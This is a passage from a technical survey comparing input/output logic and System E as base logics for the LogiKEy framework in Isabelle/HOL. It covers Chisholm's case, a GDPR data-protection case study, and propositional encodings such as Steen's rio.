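Benzmüller, Farjami, Meder and Parent tested out3 on Chisholm's case, first without constraints. Together with recycling, the first two norms give f(⊤) ≤ t, so telling is obligatory whatever the facts. Since ¬h entails ⊤, monotonicity gives f(¬h) ≤ t. But the third norm gives f(¬h) ≤ ¬t, so f(¬h) is a contradiction and every formula is an output. This derivation does not need the KT axiom.

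For the constrained version, the operator takes the set of norms as an additional argument, which lets Isabelle quantify over subsets. Farjami and Pasetto set C = A and treated two situations:

- **Jones does not help.** Every subset containing (⊤, h) conflicts with the facts. The other two norms form the unique maximal subset, and both sceptical and credulous output contain ¬t.
- **Jones helps.** All three norms survive, and the output contains both h and t.

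These proofs explicitly assume that the two remaining norms give an output consistent with ¬h, and that the full set gives an output consistent with h. In a proof by hand, both assumptions are obvious because h and t are independent letters. In a shallow embedding, however, h and t are arbitrary sets of points, so h can be true everywhere in some models. In those models ¬h is a contradiction, and no output is consistent with it. The user therefore has to supply the consistency claims or add an axiom that rules out such models. A larger code would need more such claims, and a false one could make the prover's conclusions worthless.

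Steen's program *rio* avoids this difficulty by working outside HOL. It reduces constrained and unconstrained output to satisfiability problems in propositional logic, where the letters are independent and a solver can check consistency directly. It also returns a finite set of formulas from which the whole output follows, so users do not have to guess an obligation and then test it. Farjami and Pasetto acknowledge that such encodings perform well, but point out that users can also prove general results about normative systems in HOL.

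## Input/output logic as a base layer for LogiKEy

Any fault in a LogiKEy base logic carries over to the legal theories and applications that engineers build on it. If the logic makes everything obligatory once someone breaks a rule, careful drafting of the rules cannot help. In the LogiKEy paper, Benzmüller and colleagues therefore look for base logics that stay consistent when an autonomous system violates its obligations, by accident or deliberately, and that handle violations without ad hoc repairs outside the logic.

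A base logic must also support queries about whether an action complies with a regulation, whether an obligation follows from a regulation, and whether two regulations conflict. Some queries need a theorem prover and others a model finder, so the logic has to work with both. Meder's logic of time and agency did not work with Isabelle's model finders, because its models are infinite and the model finders search only for finite ones.

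### The steps for a base logic

The LogiKEy paper describes how to add a logic to the framework. After the engineers choose a logic, the main steps are as follows.

| Step | Task | The 2019 I/O embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Choose a semantics to express in HOL | Done: the modal descriptions of out2 and out4 |
| Automate | Write the semantics as HOL terms | Done |
| Assess | Check consistency and derive the logic's own rules | Partly: OR and CT, for particular norms |
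| Faithfulness | Prove soundness and completeness | Done on paper, for finite sets of norms |
| Implications | Compare what follows with what one expects | Partly: a few examples, with violations tried under out2 |
| Benchmarks | Test the automation on shared problems | Open: few benchmarks exist |

Out4's behaviour when norms are violated is a reason to revise an earlier choice. Farjami and Pasetto's embedding of constrained output in effect repeats the steps with a new semantics. It also completes more of the assessment by proving the derivation rules as general lemmas.

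Benzmüller and colleagues treat faithfulness as the main criterion of success, but they still ask for benchmarks, because a proof on paper does not guarantee that the code is free of bugs. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* offers a way to narrow the gap between proof and code, using propositional modal logic as its example. It links a deep embedding with two shallow ones. In the "maximal" shallow embedding, a formula is a function of the set of worlds, the accessibility relation, the valuation and the current world. In the "minimal" one, it is a function of the current world alone, and the relation and valuation are constants. Isabelle's automatic tools can then prove that the versions agree.

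The 2019 I/O embedding has the minimal form, so the same technique should apply to its step from modal logic to HOL. The step from out2 to modal logic would remain a proof on paper. Checking this second step by machine would require defining out2 itself in HOL, including complete sets, and proving Makinson and van der Torre's theorem there.

Steen reports that only a few small benchmarks exist for I/O logic and calls a representative collection a medium- to long-term goal. The situation is only slightly better for dyadic deontic logics. Benzmüller and his co-authors tested System E on standard problems about violated obligations, but knew of no other prover for its first-order version to compare it with.

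### Conditional obligation in System E

System E is the worked example in the LogiKEy paper. Its conditional obligation O(x/a) is true when x holds in all the best worlds where a holds. A world counts as best among the a-worlds if it is at least as good as every one of them. In HOL this becomes

O := λx λa λw ∀v ((a v ∧ ∀u (a u → r v u)) → x v)

where r v u now means that v is at least as good as u. The whole embedding takes about 30 lines of Isabelle, and it is faithful.

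In System E, O(x/a) is a formula, so a user can deny that an obligation holds, or make one obligation depend on another, with the ordinary connectives. The norm (a, x) in I/O logic is a pair. Using connectives this way requires obligations to have truth values, which Makinson and van der Torre wanted to avoid. System E also has O(a/a) as an axiom, so given that a company has processed data unlawfully, it ought to have done so. I/O logic does not return its input as an obligation in this way.

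I/O logic and System E differ most in how they treat added facts. In I/O logic, the rule SI guarantees that an obligation still holds whatever is added to the input. If a tenant with a cat must pay a deposit, so must a tenant with a cat and a guide dog, even if the landlord meant to exempt guide-dog owners. In System E, O(deposit/cat) does not imply O(deposit/cat ∧ guide dog), because the best worlds with both animals may not be among the best worlds with a cat, so they need not be worlds where the tenant pays a deposit.

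That allows exceptions, but adding an irrelevant fact can also cancel an obligation. A stronger version of System E reduces this problem by requiring the ranking of worlds to be transitive. O(x/a) then implies O(x/a ∧ b) unless b is forbidden given a. If b is not forbidden, some best a-world has b. Any best world with both a and b is at least as good as that one and, by transitivity, at least as good as every a-world. So it is also a best a-world, and x holds there.

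Isabelle proved this implication automatically. Nitpick then found a model in which the principle holds but the ranking is not transitive, so the two are not equivalent. Such queries are about a logic as a whole rather than any one set of norms.

### The data-protection case study

Benzmüller and colleagues compared System E with standard deontic logic on a fuller version of the data-protection example. This version has the same rules on lawful processing, erasure and keeping data, but adds two people, Mary and Peter, and two items of data, d1 and d2. The GDPR protects any data that belong to a European. Peter is European, d1 belongs to him, and someone has processed it unlawfully.

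In standard deontic logic, the rules and facts were inconsistent. Nitpick found no model, and a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. The reasoning is short:

1. The data are protected, so they ought to be processed lawfully.
2. They were not processed lawfully, so they ought to be erased.
3. It ought to be that, if they are protected and processed lawfully, they are kept. With line 1, this gives an obligation to keep them.
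4. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that excludes conflicting obligations, so lines 2 and 3 are contradictory.

The provers also derived an obligation to kill Mary. They did not need the axiom in line 4, because obligations to erase and to keep the same data already imply an obligation to do anything at all.

The contradiction depends partly on how one writes the third rule. If "ought" applied only to keeping the data, the rule would not apply to d1, and line 3 would not follow. But the rule's instance for d1 would then follow from the fact that d1 was processed unlawfully, so it would be redundant. Formalisations of such cases in standard deontic logic tend to be either contradictory or redundant.

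System E passed the same tests. Each rule became a conditional obligation, and the condition for erasure included unlawful processing. Nitpick found a model of the rules and facts, which proves them consistent, and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary. A search for a contradiction, limited to 20 seconds, found none.

The tests did not include the practical question of whether the company must now erase d1. The answer depends on whether the query includes the condition that d1 is protected and was processed unlawfully. Facts about the current world have no influence on which obligations hold, because the current world w does not appear after the λ in the HOL term for O. With the condition, the obligation to erase d1 is one of the axioms. Without it, System E yields an obligation to keep d1, because the best worlds overall are ones with lawful processing, and in the best of those the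 company keeps the data.

An application built on System E must therefore put the relevant facts into the condition of each query, and adding a fact can remove an obligation. If the condition also includes the fact that the data are stored in Paris, the obligation to erase no longer follows from these axioms. With a transitive ranking it does follow, but only if the user also states that storage in Paris is not forbidden in these circumstances. Under out2, the company must erase the data whatever else the input contains.

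System E separates a violated obligation from its remedy better than out2 or constrained output does. The obligation to process data lawfully remains true under its original condition, so an auditor can compare it with the facts. The obligation to erase the data holds under the condition that it was processed unlawfully. Out2 returns both obligations in one output, while constrained output drops the violated one.

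The rules in the case study also begin with "for every item of data d". System E's embedding includes quantifiers, which take five lines of Isabelle. The 2019 I/O embedding has only propositional letters, so each item would need its own norms. The HOL embedding of the modal logic K already extends to quantifiers, but the theorem that connects K with out2 is about propositional formulas. A quantified version of the I/O embedding would need a new proof of faithfulness. There is demand for a quantified version. Steen points to DAPRECO, a legal knowledge base that encodes much of the data-protection regulation in a first-order variant of I/O logic.

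### Definitions and exceptions in legal rules

On this evidence, System E is the more mature base layer. The argument for adding I/O logic is that it fits legal texts well. A statute is a list of rules, and I/O logic keeps that list explicit, so one can ask which rule produced an obligation or what would change without that rule. Benzmüller and colleagues also take two requirements for legal reasoning from Palmirani and others. A system should represent constitutive rules, such as the definition of "property", as well as rules that command or forbid. It should also allow exceptions, so that a rule's conclusion holds presumably but not necessarily. They say that I/O logic and some other norm-based systems support both.

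The 2019 embedding provides the explicit list. It has no separate kind of rule for definitions, but a modeller can put them among the facts as implications, as the drunk-driving example does with the fact that a drunk driver is not careful. The embedding does not provide exceptions, because SI holds for both out2 and out4. Exceptions require constrained output and, in many cases, a ranking of the norms.

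Steen gives a realistic example from May 2020, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme. The German court held that the ruling contained serious errors of method and exceeded the European court's powers. Steen represented the dispute with nine norms. One obliges the German court to follow European rulings in general, another forbids it to follow a ruling that exceeds the European court's powers, and others express the two courts' opposing views on method. The facts include a definition under which a methodologically unsound ruling exceeds those powers.

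Without constraints, out3 produced a contradiction. Sceptical constrained output yielded only an obligation for the German court to follow the ruling if it is sound. Steen then ranked the norms. Giving priority to the German court's view of sound method and the rule about exceeded powers produced an obligation not to follow the ruling, while giving priority to the European court's view produced an obligation to follow it. The analysis showed that the outcome depends on this ranking, which the user supplies. The 2019 embedding could not have reproduced this analysis, and Farjami and Pasetto's embedding does not rank norms.

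The LogiKEy paper listed standard deontic logic and two dyadic logics as faithfully embedded, but described the work on the I/O operations out1 and out2 as "first experiments". By 2026, Farjami and Pasetto included I/O logic, along with standard deontic logic and System E, among the logics that LogiKEy supports. They added that constrained versions of I/O logic were not yet fully integrated, and set out to integrate them.

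### Automating I/O logic by other means

Anyone who only wants to compute obligations has alternatives to HOL. The modal translation by Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas covers all four operations, including out1 and out3. Makinson and van der Torre had doubted that modal logic could capture those two in any straightforward way. A model consists of one output world and any number of input worlds accessible from it. The input worlds represent ways the facts might be, and the output world is one where the triggered obligations are met. For out1, each norm (a, x) becomes □a → x, which means that if a holds in every input world, x holds in the output world. A formula y is output for the input b exactly when the translated norms entail □b → y in K.

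For the norms (a, e) and (b, e) with the input a ∨ b, out1 yields e only if □a → e and □b → e entail □(a ∨ b) → e. Take two input worlds, one where only a is true and one where only b is true, and let e be false in the output world. Then □(a ∨ b) is true there, but □a and □b are both false, so neither norm applies. The entailment fails, so out1 correctly does not yield e.

For out2 one adds an axiom that allows at most one input world. If there is exactly one and a ∨ b is true in it, then a or b is true in it, so □a or □b holds and e follows. If there are no input worlds, every boxed formula is true, all the norms apply, and e follows again. This last case does the work of the separate heads condition in the 2019 embedding. The axiom corresponds to a simple condition on accessibility:

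∀x ∀y ∀z ((r x y ∧ r x z) → y = z)

It would therefore be easy to add to the existing HOL embedding of K.

Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas also proved that deciding whether a formula is output is co-NP-complete for all four operations. In other words, the problem is about as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology, and a countermodel makes a negative answer easy to check. They reduce each query to a single propositional formula of polynomial size, with a separate copy of each letter for each world. For out2 in the running example, the main part is

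(a₁ ∨ b₁) ∧ ¬e₀ ∧ (a₁ → e₀) ∧ (b₁ → e₀)

where 1 marks the input world and 0 the output world. No assignment of truth values satisfies this formula, so there is no countermodel with an input world. A further clause, ¬e ∧ e, covers the case without input worlds and is also unsatisfiable, so e is output. For out1 the reduction uses three input worlds, one more than the number of norms, and the resulting formula is satisfiable.

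Because Steen's *rio* computes the whole output, it usually needs more than one call to a solver. For out1 it checks whether the facts entail the body of each norm. For out3 it adds the triggered heads to the facts and repeats the check until no new norm applies. The number of solver calls this takes grows at most with the square of the number of norms. For out2 it looks for minimal sets of norms such that the facts entail that at least one body in the set is true, and outputs the disjunction of each set's heads. There can be exponentially many such sets, and constrained output may require checking every subset of the norms.

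### Speed or generality

These worst cases are a poor guide to everyday performance. Steen reports no timings and leaves a practical evaluation to future work. He concedes that *rio* needs more time and memory than direct methods to test only a single formula. Farjami and Pasetto write that HOL needs more computation than such encodings, but they give no measurements either. A specialised solver would probably be faster on a large propositional code, though how much faster is unknown.

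HOL's advantage is in designing a logic, where a user can check whether a rule holds for every set of norms, or whether a condition on models is necessary, as in the tests of transitivity for System E. The 2019 I/O embedding benefits little from this because it has no term for out2 as a function of the norms. It has much of HOL's overhead but mostly handles queries that a propositional solver can also handle. Farjami and Pasetto's more general version is a better reason to use HOL.

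Engineers could also combine the two approaches by choosing and checking a logic in HOL, then running finished, propositional rules through a program like *rio*, which uses a standard input format for theorem provers. Rules with quantifiers would have to stay in HOL for now. Steen plans to extend *rio* to first-order reasoning and says the main motivation for the work is to automate such rules.

### Uses since 2025

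Recent work on the I/O layer has mostly extended the logic. Farjami's *Normative Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2026) adds preferences to I/O logic. Farjami and Pasetto cite it as a separate route to faithful HOL embeddings. It starts from the operational semantics, whereas their embedding starts from the derivation rules.

They also cite *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), by Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, on controlling which logic is used to verify the reasoning of large language models. They mention it in connection with systems that combine symbolic and statistical methods, where exceptions and context matter. The other LogiKEy applications they list include work on the right to know and on mental privacy, but they do not connect either with I/O logic.

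Neither the LogiKEy paper nor Farjami and Pasetto describe a deployed system that uses the I/O layer. Farjami and Pasetto use Chisholm's case, with three norms, as their demonstration and leave applications in explainable AI and the design of normative systems to future work.
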